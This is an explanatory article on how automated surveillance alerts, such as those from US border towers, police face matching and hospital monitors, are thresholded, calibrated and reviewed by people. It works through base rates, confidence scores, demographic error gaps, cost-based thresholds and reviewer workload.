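# Human oversight of automated surveillance and alerting systems: thresholds, review of errors and responsibility after deployment

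## How an automated alert gets from a sensor to an action

An automated surveillance system monitors a place, a crowd or a stream of text without a person watching, and sends an alert when its software detects something it was set up to find. An alert is a message that calls for a response from a person or another system. Police forces use these systems to find wanted people in the street, schools to spot guns on camera, hospitals to flag patients who are getting worse, and armed forces to identify incoming missiles. The sensors vary widely, but the sequence is nearly the same in each case. A sensor registers a signal, a classifier (software that sorts inputs into categories) labels it, a rule determines whether that label triggers an alert, and somebody decides what to do about it.

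The surveillance towers along the borders of the United States show the sequence well, partly because government auditors write about them. The towers belong to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that includes the Border Patrol. The *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, says CBP had 803 towers in the field, but gives the number as 830 a page later. CBP plans to have about 2,300 by March 2034. Some of the existing towers are older camera towers, and CBP is still adding autonomous functions to them.

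### One detection, step by step

An autonomous tower is a relocatable 33-foot mast with radar, day and night cameras and a computer that runs the detection software on site, according to HigherGov's *CBP* listing. According to CBP's 2020 description, reported by Construction Dive, the radar scans for movement. When it finds some, the tower turns a camera towards it and the software analyses the picture.

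The classifier then labels the moving object as a person, a vehicle or an animal. It normally also gives the label a confidence score, which rises with the strength of the match but is not a probability unless someone has calibrated it. The system raises an alert if the score is at or above a set threshold. Suppose the threshold for "person" is 0.70. A walker in the open scores 0.83 and triggers an alert, but the same walker half hidden by brush scores 0.64 and does not. A walker mislabelled as an animal also triggers no alert, even if the score is high.

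Border Patrol agents receive the alert as a sound and a visual signal, through a web page or a mobile app. Much of the appeal is that agents do not have to watch screens. However, agents who wait for alerts see only what has crossed the threshold, so they lose the chance to spot a figure on live video that the software has missed. Newer equipment further limits what they can see. Defense One (2026) reported that the contractor GDIT has designed a tower that recognises images on site, so it does not need to send full-quality video to human monitors. The tower can therefore use a satellite link with less capacity, but the person reviewing an alert has to work from whatever the tower transmits.

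The agent looks at the image and decides what the object is and whether it poses a threat, which CBP calls the final determination. *California Coastal Community Must Reject CBP's AI-Powered Surveillance Tower* (2026), by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, quotes a CBP privacy document that gives two outcomes for an event, further investigation or dismissal. If the agent chooses to investigate, someone drives out and finds a person, a stray animal or an empty track. Often nobody knows for certain whether the alert was right until then, and if nobody goes, they may never find out.

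### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Every object that passes a tower falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is a real event and whether the system raises an alert. In an invented example, sensors along a stretch of border pick up 1,000,000 moving objects a day. Nearly all are cattle, deer, blowing brush and ordinary traffic, and 100 are real events, meaning people crossing on foot.

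| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Real event (100) | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| No real event (999,900) | about 1,000 false positives | about 998,900 true negatives |

The base rate is the share of observed objects that are real events, here 100 in a million, or 0.01%. Recall is the share of real events that produce an alert. This system has a recall of 90%, so it detects 90 people and misses 10. Its false positive rate is 0.1%, so it wrongly flags one in every thousand objects that are not events. With 999,900 such objects, it produces about 1,000 false alerts a day.

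Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. The agents receive about 1,090 alerts, 90 of them correct, so precision is about 8%. In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The false alert rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of things scanned. Here it is 0.1%, practically the same as the false positive rate, because almost everything scanned is a non-event. It is often confused with the share of alerts that are false, which here is about 92%. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise a false alert rate of one in a thousand even though about eleven in twelve of the alerts that agents receive are wrong.

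Accuracy, the share of all objects that the system handles correctly, is misleading here. The example system scores 99.9%, but a tower with its software switched off would score 99.99%, because it would never send an alert and so would be wrong only about the 100 people.

The same software's precision changes with the base rate, even when recall and the false positive rate stay fixed. If 10,000 of the million objects were real events, the tower would produce 9,000 correct alerts and 990 false ones, a precision of about 90%. In a quiet sector with 10 real events, precision would fall below 1%. A precision figure from a busy test site is therefore a poor guide for a buyer who wants to monitor a remote valley. When events are this rare, precision also depends far more on the false positive rate than on recall. In the original example, perfect recall would raise precision only from 8% to 9%,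 while a tenfold cut in the false positive rate would raise it to 47%.

Agents, as well as the software, can produce false negatives. If agents wrongly dismiss 9 of the 90 correct alerts, the tower and agents together have caught 81 people, and their joint recall is 81%. CBP could calculate precision from a well-kept log of alerts, because each false positive leaves an alert that someone can check. It would need some other source of information to calculate recall, because the log would not include people the system never flagged.

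### What the government discloses about the towers

GAO's assessment of CBP's tower programme does not give a false alert rate or an alert threshold. CBP's November 2021 requirements for the programme set three key performance targets, for detection, availability and data transmission. GAO lists all three as met for the older tower systems, but testing of future deployments had not begun. The assessment does not give the level of the detection target, so a reader cannot tell what recall it implies. The availability and data transmission targets concern whether the equipment works rather than whether its alerts are right. A related CBP project is meant to combine sensor data and classify detections as potential threats, for agents to use in deciding how to respond. Testing of that project against its targets had not begun either.

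DHS publishes an annual inventory of its uses of AI. The 2024 edition covered 158 active uses, including a CBP system that tells people, animals and vehicles apart at the border, according to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*. White House rules at the time required agencies to explain the risks of any "rights-impacting" AI, meaning AI whose output served as "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights. DHS decided that the border system fell outside this definition because an agent reviews its output before deciding anything, so DHS did not have to describe the system's risks and safeguards. The article objected that the tool's whole purpose is to start a chain of events that ends with agents detaining people.

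Even a different ruling might not have revealed much. For every CBP system that DHS did class as affecting rights or safety, except those with a deadline extension, the inventory had the same stock paragraph, to the effect that CBP had tested the system and that details might be sensitive.

Congress has since made accuracy a condition of funding, at least in words. The 2025 budget law requires the towers it pays for to "accurately detect, identify, classify and track items of interest in real time". CBP has certified that GDIT's towers meet this requirement, according to a company announcement in HSToday's *GDIT’s Autonomous Surveillance Towers Certified by U.S. Customs and Border Protection*. The public cannot tell from the certification how many people per hundred a tower may miss and still pass.

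Most of what outsiders know about misses comes from journalists. *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026), an investigation for MIT Technology Review, describes the death of José Morales Bernal, who crossed into New Mexico on April 8, 2024, within range of three towers. Landfill workers saw him before the Border Patrol did, and he died of exposure 360 feet from the nearest tower. The investigation compared nearly 4,000 places where human remains were found with the positions of nearly 600 towers, and counted more than 1,050 deaths within the towers' advertised range between 2015 and early 2026, as summarised in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review investigation finds over 1,050 migrant deaths* (2026). More than 110 of the dead were within range of towers that the defence company Anduril has built since 2021.

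The 1,050 deaths do not give a miss rate for the towers, because the number of people who crossed in view of them and survived is unknown. Anduril replied that an incident near a tower does not mean the tower missed a detection. This is correct, since the tower may have been out of order or may have sent an alert that nobody answered, but the investigation did find that most of the deaths were outside the towers' blind spots.

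Accounts that current and former agents gave the reporters are more useful for locating the failures. Some described false negatives, in which software classified groups of people as cattle or towers failed to capture crossings at all. Others said they were stretched too thin to respond to alerts. In those cases the failure came after a correct detection, so better software would not fix it.

### The choices people make along the path

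Somebody has to decide which of these steps the system may take alone. A system's deployment boundary is the set of stated limits on where it may operate, what it may detect and what it may do without a person's approval. A border tower, for example, may turn its camera and send an alert by itself, but an agent decides the rest. CBP's internal directive on AI forbids staff to take law enforcement action based on AI alone, according to the press summary in Briefly's *Here are Custom and Border Protection's rules for using AI*. This division of labour can change. In 2024 only one of the twelve components in CBP's technology hub for the border was autonomous, and the plan was to reach nine, according to an analysis by The Markup (2024), a news site that covers technology.

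Someone has to choose the alert threshold, which determines the balance between missed people and false alerts. Someone also has to decide who reviews the alerts, how many reviewers there are and what other work they do during the shift. On the northern border, staffing of the specialists who monitor surveillance technology has been below target, and GAO found that CBP had no plan with strategies to close the gap.

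Whether anyone finds the errors is also a matter of choice. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026), CBP has had the means to audit the deaths near its towers since at least 2015, but sources told the MIT Technology Review reporters that it has never done so. The privacy document that EFF quoted includes a possible 30-day limit on keeping images and, elsewhere, an instruction to staff not to delete training data. Remains can lie in the desert for months before anyone finds them, and by then a 30-day limit would have removed the images that might show what was in the tower's view.

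The last question is who is responsible for the result. Anduril is the provider, the organisation that makes the system, and it told the reporters that CBP operates the towers once they are delivered. CBP is the deployer, the organisation that uses them. A deployer may or may not have a system owner, a named person who is responsible for the system's performance and has the power to change or stop it. The tower programme has run since 2022 without the approved baseline of cost, schedule and performance goals that DHS normally uses to hold large programmes to account.

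## What a confidence score does and does not tell you

The meaning of a confidence score depends on the kind of software that produced it. An agent who gets a tower alert with a score of 0.83 may well read it as an 83% chance that the software is right. That reading is sometimes close to the truth but often far off, because the score measures something else.

### Three kinds of score

An object detector, such as the software in a border tower, draws boxes around things in a picture and scores each box for every class it knows. In a common design the network computes a raw number z for each class, called a logit, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

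score for class k = exp(z_k) ÷ (sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j)

If the logits for person, animal and vehicle are 3, 1 and 0, the scores are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the box gets the label "person" with a confidence score of 0.84. The formula makes the scores add up to 1 whatever the logits are, so their sum is not evidence that they are probabilities.

A face matcher turns each face into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists stored for people on a watchlist, and returns a similarity score instead of assigning the face to a class. Vendors choose their own scales. According to *Comparison Scores*, the software company Aware uses a logarithm of the false match rate, which is the share of comparisons between different people that would wrongly count as a match. A score of 6 on that scale corresponds to one false match in a million comparisons. Other products use a scale from 0 to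 1, and a 0.8 from one may not mean the same as a 0.8 from another.

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in text. If users ask how confident it is, it writes a figure such as "90%" the same way it writes the rest of the answer, by predicting the next piece of text. Anyone with access to the model's internals can instead read the probability it gave to the words of its answer, which often differs from the figure it wrote.

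### Why 0.64 from a face matcher is not a 64% chance

Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) recommends a threshold of 0.64 for police use of live facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. At a similar setting of 0.6, 2,067 of 2,077 alerts by London's police were correct (99.5%), according to a briefing from UK Parliament POST, Parliament's science and technology office. The briefing calls this setting an "accuracy threshold", which could lead readers to expect that 60% of matches are correct.

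A similarity score does not include the base rate, which here is the share of searched faces that belong to people on the list. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the Cognitec software used in the UK's Police National Database. The test ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a database of about 180,000 photographs and 3,914 searches for people who were not. At a threshold of 0.80, 99.0% of searches for people in the database found the right person, and 2.7% of searches for people not in it returned a stranger.

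Suppose the police run 1,000 searches at those rates. If 500 of the faces belong to people in the database, the software returns 495 correct matches and about 14 false ones, so 97% of matches are right. If only 10 of the faces belong to people in the database, it returns about 10 correct matches and 27 false ones, so only 27% are right.

The length of the list matters too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition algorithms, gives the relation in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*:

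chance of a false match in one search = 1 − (1 − false match rate)^N ≈ N × false match rate

Here N is the number of people on the list. A threshold with a false match rate of one in a million gives a 1% chance of a false match on a list of 10,000 and about 16% on a list of 180,000. The formula holds for software that compares the face with each entry in turn, as most software does. Some algorithms adjust their scores so that the chance of a false match stays constant as the list grows.

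Forensic laboratories deal with the missing information by converting the score into a likelihood ratio. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) explains that a ratio of 1,000 should mean the score is 1,000 times more probable if the pictures show the same person than if they show different people. A court or an investigator then multiplies the prior odds by the ratio. If the prior odds are about one in 10,000, a ratio of 1,000 leaves only a 9% chance that the match is right.

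### Checking scores against outcomes

A score is calibrated if, among all items that receive the score s, a share s turn out to be correct. Nobody can tell this from the software. Someone has to collect alerts whose outcome is known, sort them into bins by score, and compare the average score in each bin with the share that were correct. The result is a reliability table. This one uses 500 invented alerts from a system with a threshold of 0.60:

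| Score | Alerts | Average score | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60–0.70 | 200 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.100 |
| 0.70–0.80 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.80–0.90 | 100 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.90–1.00 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the table into one number. With N alerts in total and n_b in bin b:

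ECE = sum over bins of (n_b ÷ N) × |share correct in b − average score in b|

The last column adds up to 0.156, so the scores are off by about 16 percentage points on average. Alerts above 0.90 are correct about as often as their scores indicate, but those just over the threshold are wrong more often than right. The top bin has only 50 alerts, so the true share correct could plausibly lie anywhere between 87% and 99%. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) favors bins with equal numbers of items, which avoids nearly empty ones.

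A low ECE does not make a score useful. In the example, 298 of the 500 alerts were correct, so software that gave every alert a score of 0.596 would have an ECE of zero, but its scores would not help anyone decide which alerts to check first. The table has no data below 0.60, so to learn the effect of a lower threshold, someone would have to label a sample of detections that never became alerts.

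*Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) describes hospital software that flags unusual treatment decisions, such as a missing order for a drug that similar patients nearly always get. The software was trained on the records of heart surgery patients from 2002 to 2004 and run on records from 2005 and 2006. Fifteen physicians then reviewed 222 of its alerts. Three physicians judged each alert, which counted as true if at least two of them found it useful. The true alert rate rose from 0.25 for the lowest-scoring alerts to 0.66 for those scoring between 0.8 and 1.0.

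The scores were therefore informative, but a 0.9 did not mean a 90% chance that an alert was useful. The score estimated how unusual a decision was, and an unusual decision can be a good one. One false alert recommended heparin, which prevents clots, for a patient who was going back to surgery because of bleeding. The bleeding was recorded only in the free-text notes, which the software did not use. The labels were also not fully reliable, since in the group that disagreed most, two physicians gave the same verdict on only 59% of alerts. The study used only past records, so it could not measure how tired or interrupted staff would respond to the alerts on a ward.

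### Repairing scores

The simplest way to correct a detector's confidence scores is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the score for "person" falls from 0.84 to 0.63. The label stays the same because division keeps the logits in order. Engineers choose the T that gives the correct labels in a held-out set of examples the highest probability. A T above 1 lowers overconfident scores, and a T below 1 raises underconfident ones. Other methods fit a curve from scores to observed frequencies. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that such recalibration sharply reduced the ECE of every detector it tested, on every dataset.

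Recalibration does not always help. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) found that temperature scaling slightly increased a drone detector's expected calibration error, from 0.051 to 0.058. The scores changed but the cut-offs did not, so the number of detections that passed the lowest cut-off fell from 102,801 to 41,000. Anyone who recalibrates a working system also has to reset its threshold, or its alerts will change without anyone deciding they should.

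Conformal prediction does not change the scores, but uses labelled examples to set a cut-off with a known error rate. Suppose a tower's operator has 99 labelled detections and will accept a 10% error rate. The operator subtracts the true label's score from 1 for each detection and takes the 90th smallest result, say 0.70. (With n examples and an accepted error rate α, the operator takes the result ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest.) From then on the system keeps every label that scores at least 0.30. A box that scores 0.55 for person, 0.40 for animal and 0.05 for vehicle is labelled "person or animal", and the system can send it to a reviewer.

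With a 90% target, conformal prediction guarantees at least a 90% probability that its set of labels contains the true one, however badly calibrated the classifier is. A poor classifier produces larger sets. The guarantee assumes that the new data and the calibration data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. The 90% is also an average over all cases, and *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that it does not hold for each class separately. When the exchangeability assumption fails, coverage can fall far below the target. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of models that predict kidney disease, coverage was only 22% to 25% on a different population of patients, despite a 90% target.

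A related method, conformal risk control, sets an alert threshold directly. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, take the highest threshold t that satisfies

(n ÷ (n + 1)) × (average share of objects missed at t) + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration images and α the share of objects the operator is willing to miss. With 99 images and α = 20%, the detector may miss at most 19.2% of objects on the calibration images. New images from the same conditions will then, on average, have no more than 20% missed. Taylor and colleagues set the threshold on clear days and tried it at night, when it missed 28% to 36% of objects. Thresholds calibrated on night images brought the misses back within the limit, but at a cost of 43 to 117 false alarms per image, far too many for anyone to review.

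### Darkness, weather and distance

A detector's confidence scores can remain well calibrated in bad conditions even as its detection performance drops. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime road scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The three detectors from the widely used YOLO family had an expected calibration error (ECE) at or below about 0.02 in every condition, but at night their average precision, a standard measure that combines precision and recall, fell by more than half.

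The best YOLO model's precision for people was 75% in clear daylight and 74% at night, but its recall fell from 55% to 36%. The boxes it drew at night were about as trustworthy as those it drew in daylight, but it missed more people. ECE leaves out those misses because it is calculated only from the boxes the model draws. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that detectors do not output a probability that a patch of ground is empty. An operator who sees no alert therefore has no score to consult.

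Other detectors also did worse on calibration. The ECE of DETR, a transformer-based detector, rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night. YOLO's good result may not carry over to other training data. *Ev-YOLO* (2026) trained the smallest of the three YOLO models on a different set of driving scenes and found that it became substantially overconfident in bad weather.

Distant objects look smaller in the image and get lower scores, even when the detector has found them. Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, studied three detectors that search for whatever the user describes in words. One of them gave objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels an average score of 0.18 and large ones 0.52. To find half of the small objects, a user would need a threshold of 0.13, compared with 0.48 for the large ones. A threshold of 0.13 would also let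 through many false detections of large objects. Scores also depended on the wording of the query. For the same large objects, the average score was 0.40 when the query named the category, as in "a dog", and 0.19 when it was "an object". Rewriting a query can therefore change which detections trigger an alert, even if the operator leaves the threshold alone.

### Confidence that a model puts into words

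A model's stated confidence can stay nearly constant even when its accuracy falls. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested two small models on 100 photographs of food with four possible answers each, first clean and then degraded in 18 ways. One of them, Qwen2-VL-2B, was right 99% of the time on the clean photographs. On the darkest versions it was right 22% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, but its stated confidence still averaged 87%.

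The same model's internal probabilities were much better at separating right answers from wrong ones in most conditions, but they too failed in the darkest pictures. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, made calibration worse there, raising the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.65 to 0.76. Rescaling cannot add information to probabilities that hardly vary. Ferdous recommends checking a picture's quality before it reaches the model, which for a camera could be as simple as a brightness test.

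Larger models have similar trouble. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 questions about images. The model's average confidence was 99.9%, but it got only 55.6% of the questions right, so no confidence threshold can filter out its wrong answers. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, found that a model can recheck its reasoning several times, reach a wrong answer and still report high confidence, even after training meant to calibrate its confidence.

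Calibration varies among frontier models, and much of the evidence comes from text. On question-answering tasks in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a stated confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was not buried. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 text questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The best calibrated, Claude Opus 4.6, was underconfident. A deployer therefore has to use its own images to test the exact model it plans to deploy.

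### Objects the classifier never learned

A softmax detector whose only classes are people, animals and vehicles has to divide its scores among those three, even when the camera records a drone or a sheet of plastic in the wind. The formula uses only the differences between logits. Logits of 12, 9 and 9 give the first class a score of 0.91, and so do logits of 2, −1 and −1, although the raw evidence for every class is far weaker in the second case. Many detectors add a "background" class or score each class separately, so they can reject an object, but they are not guaranteed to reject an unfamiliar one. Calibration does not solve this, because it relies on labelled examples, which contain only what someone thought to include.

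One remedy is a separate novelty check. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes one for autonomous ships that compares each camera frame with a store of ordinary scenes and raises a flag if none is similar enough. In a small test, it caught every anomaly and wrongly flagged about 4% of normal frames. However, the anomalies had been edited into the pictures. Also, at the full system's speed of 30 to 60 frames a minute, 4% would mean one or two false flags every minute.

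### Groups of people with different score distributions

A single threshold treats groups equally only if their scores follow the same distribution, and face matchers often give pairs of strangers from some groups higher scores than pairs from others. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* traces false positives to these shifted scores, which occur even with excellent photographs and can arise when the training data contain too few faces from a group. Missed matches depend more on the quality of the photograph. For example, underexposure raises the miss rate for people with dark skin.

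In the National Physical Laboratory test of the Cognitec software, error rates at a fixed threshold differed between demographic groups. At 0.80, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match for 0.04% of White subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. A threshold of 0.90 removed all the false matches, but the rate of missed matches then differed between groups. The software found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian subjects, 91% for White subjects and 87% for Black subjects.

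Converting scores to likelihood ratios does not remove the problem if the same conversion is used for everyone. Geradts tested eight face recognition systems on 4,991 computer-generated people from 18 ancestry groups. Results hardly differed between groups on passport photographs. On surveillance stills and video, false matches were two to three times as common as average for Afro-Caribbean, South Asian and Southeast Asian faces, and close to zero for European faces. A single conversion therefore overstated the evidence against the first three groups and understated it for Europeans, with a roughly fivefold difference between the extremes.

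Generated faces can exaggerate such effects, and a second image generator halved the difference. Real faces showed a gap in the same general direction, at least as large in one collection and much smaller in another. Geradts also tried a correction that compares each score with the same face's 100 highest scores in a mixed pool of 600 faces, which requires no information about anyone's ancestry. On the generated video, this cut the ratio between the highest and lowest groups' false match rates from 33 to 12.

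## Choosing the threshold from costs, base rates and reviewers' time

A calibrated score gives the probability that a detection is real, but an operator still has to choose how high that probability must be before the system sends an alert. A 5% chance that a moving shape is a person may justify an alert in the desert in July, while a 5% chance that a car has stolen plates probably does not justify a police stop. The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is and how many alerts the recipients can handle.

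### The cost rule

Let p be the calibrated probability that a detection is a real event, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. An alert is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Silence has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The system should send an alert when that is the cheaper choice, or when the two are equal:

(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN, which rearranges to p ≥ C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

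If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. At that threshold, a surveillance tower will sometimes send agents after a shape that is 97% likely to be a deer, and this is justified because the remaining 3% is above the threshold.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general form of the rule that also allows for the costs of correct decisions. The costs need not be in money, and only their ratio matters, so doubling both doesn't change the threshold. Elkan also points out that standard learning methods aim for accuracy and so in effect use a threshold of 0.5, which is right only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

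Costs can differ from one item to the next. In Elkan's example of a bank checking card payments, refusing a legitimate purchase costs the bank $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a fraudulent purchase loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 purchase once the chance of fraud reaches 23%, but a $1,000 purchase at 3.8%. By the same logic, a border tower could use a lower threshold on days when the heat is dangerous.

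The formula has no term for the base rate because p already includes it. This causes trouble when a system moves to a new site, where the old probabilities no longer hold. Elkan gives a correction, which is simplest in odds, meaning p ÷ (1 − p):

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate ÷ odds of the old base rate)

Suppose engineers calibrate a detector at a test site where 10% of detections are real, and it gives a picture a score of 0.50. In a quiet sector where 0.1% of detections are real, the same picture has only a 0.9% probability of being real, which is below the 2% threshold. An operator who kept the old scores would have to raise the threshold from 0.02 to about 0.69 to get the right decisions. The correction assumes that neither people nor deer look different to the sensor from one site to the other.

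### Fixing the false alarm rate

Radar engineers often cannot use the cost rule, because they do not know how often an enemy aircraft will appear. They choose the highest false alarm probability they can tolerate, and then detect as many targets as possible within that limit. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved how to do this. As *Integrated Sensing and Communications* (2026) sets out, the detector computes a likelihood ratio for each signal y:

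Λ = (probability of y if a target is present) ÷ (probability of y if there is only noise)

The Neyman–Pearson test declares a target when the likelihood ratio Λ exceeds a cut-off γ. The engineer sets γ so that noise alone exceeds it no more often than the false alarm limit allows. No other test with the same false alarm rate detects more targets.

In the simplest case, the detector measures the power of the returning signal, and the chance that noise alone exceeds the threshold T is exp(−T ÷ average noise power). To limit false alarms to one per million checks, T has to be 13.8 times the average noise power. A radar that checks 100,000 patches of sky a second would then produce a false alarm about every ten seconds.

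Noise changes with the weather and the terrain, so many radars continuously estimate it from the patches around the one they are checking and adjust the threshold to match. Engineers call this constant false alarm rate detection. It keeps the operator's workload steady, but in heavy rain the threshold rises and the radar misses more weak targets. The operator may not notice these misses because the number of alarms looks normal.

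The cost rule can also be written as a cut-off on the likelihood ratio. With base rate b, it says to alert when

Λ ≥ (C_FP ÷ C_FN) × (1 − b) ÷ b

The two rules therefore rank detections identically and differ only in how they set the cut-off. If one object in 10,000 is a real event and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is about 200.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) recommends the Neyman–Pearson rule where base rates are hard to know and costs are difficult or impossible to assign. *Detecting a target with quantum entanglement* (2020) gives a military example, in which missing an enemy plane may do far more damage than a false alarm. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) describes a reversed version of the rule that limits misses and then minimises false alarms, for cases where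 a miss is the more severe error.

A fixed false alarm rate suits a control room with a fixed staff, because the limit determines how many false alerts arrive. However, when real events become rarer and precision falls, the limit stays the same, whereas the cost rule would raise the cut-off. The cost rule works better for an operator with calibrated scores, a reasonable estimate of the base rate and harms that can be compared, such as a hospital with years of patient records.

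### Two thresholds and a review band

A system can also pass a detection to a person before acting on it. In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to decide, which researchers call the reject option. Chow's rule assigns a loss of 1 to every error and a loss of c to every review. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes the rule as two thresholds on p, the probability that a detection is correct: the system accepts the item if p is above 1 − c, dismisses it if p is below c, and otherwise leaves it undecided. If c is 0.2, a person reviews everything from 0.2 to 0.8. If c is above 0.5, the band disappears, because a review then has a higher expected loss than an automatic decision.

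In surveillance the two errors seldom cost the same. Suppose that missing a real event costs 500, acting on a false one costs 20 and a review costs 1, in whatever unit the operator likes. For an item with probability p, the expected costs are:

- dismiss it: 500p
- act on it without review: 20(1 − p)
- send it to a reviewer who is always right: 1

Review is cheaper than dismissal when 500p > 1, or p > 0.002. It is cheaper than automatic action when 20(1 − p) > 1, or p < 0.95. A perfect reviewer should therefore see every case with p between 0.002 and 0.95. Without a reviewer, the system would use a single threshold of 20 ÷ 520, or about 0.038.

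Now suppose the reviewer wrongly dismisses 10% of real events and wrongly confirms 10% of false ones. A review then costs

1 + 0.1 × 500p + 0.1 × 20(1 − p) = 3 + 48p

Setting this equal to 500p gives a lower edge of 3 ÷ 452, or 0.0066. Setting it equal to 20(1 − p) gives an upper edge of 17 ÷ 68, or 0.25. The two kinds of mistake affect different ends of the band:

| Reviewer | Review from | Review up to |
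|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0.002 | 0.95 |
| Wrongly confirms 10% of false events | 0.006 | 0.94 |
| Wrongly dismisses 10% of real events | 0.0022 | 0.27 |
| Does both | 0.0066 | 0.25 |

Wrong confirmations raise the lower edge. Almost every item near that edge is false, so the 10% risk of an unnecessary response triples the cost of each review. Wrong dismissals bring down the upper edge. For 100 items with p = 0.5, acting on all of them without review costs 1,000, because 50 of the responses are false. The imperfect reviewer costs 100 in time, wrongly dismisses 5 real events at a cost of 2,500, and wrongly confirms 5 false ones at a cost of 100. The total is 2,700, so reviewing these items is worse than acting on all of them.

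That result depends on what "act" means. A false-response cost of 20 might suit a patrol car driving past to look. If the action is an armed stop with a false-response cost of 2,000, the same imperfect reviewer should see every alert from 0.31 to 0.97. Operators therefore need a separate band for each action an alert can trigger.

Law or ethics may require review above the upper edge even when the cost estimates are right. The calculation adds up costs across everyone, but the person whom police stop by mistake bears most of the harm and gets little of the benefit. That person may have a right to a decision from someone who can explain it and answer for it. Software also tends to repeat its mistakes, so a driver stopped because a camera misread the plate may be stopped again for the same reason. Where review is compulsory, the calculation is still useful for estimating how much poor review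 costs. In the example of 100 items, halving the rate of wrong dismissals would save 1,250, which would pay for a lot of training or a second reviewer.

The band also depends on accurate probabilities at its edges. Chow's rule requires only knowing which side of each threshold p falls on, not its exact value. But at a lower edge of 0.0066, even 1,000 labelled items would contain only about seven real events, a count consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.4%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) avoids the need for both probabilities and costs by limiting how many items the classifier may leave undecided and searching for the two thresholds that satisfy those limits.

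*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous items, which resemble more than one class, from novel ones, which resemble nothing in the training data. A review band is meant to catch ambiguous items, but novel ones can score outside it, so the system also needs a novelty check.

### Reviewers' time

A review cost of 1 assumes that a reviewer is free when the alert arrives. If alerts come at random times, review times also vary at random and one reviewer takes the alerts in order, then queueing theory gives

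average time to clearance = 1 ÷ (alerts the reviewer can clear per hour − alerts arriving per hour)

A reviewer who can clear 60 alerts an hour spends an average of one minute on each. If 40 alerts arrive an hour, the average time from arrival to clearance is 1 ÷ (60 − 40) hours, or 3 minutes. At 55 an hour, the average is 12 minutes, and one alert in twenty takes more than 36 minutes. At 60 or more, the queue keeps growing until the rush ends or the reviewer stops examining each alert.

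A small change in a threshold can therefore cause a long delay. The invented border system with 1,090 alerts a day sends about 45 an hour. With one such reviewer on duty at a time, an alert would take about 4 minutes on average from arrival to clearance. If a slightly lower threshold raised the false positive rate from 0.10% to 0.13%, it would take about half an hour, and by then a person on foot could be more than a mile away. Reviewers can reduce delays by sharing a queue. Two reviewers who together receive 110 alerts an hour clear them in about 6 minutes on average, compared with 12 if each has a separate queue of 55 an hour.

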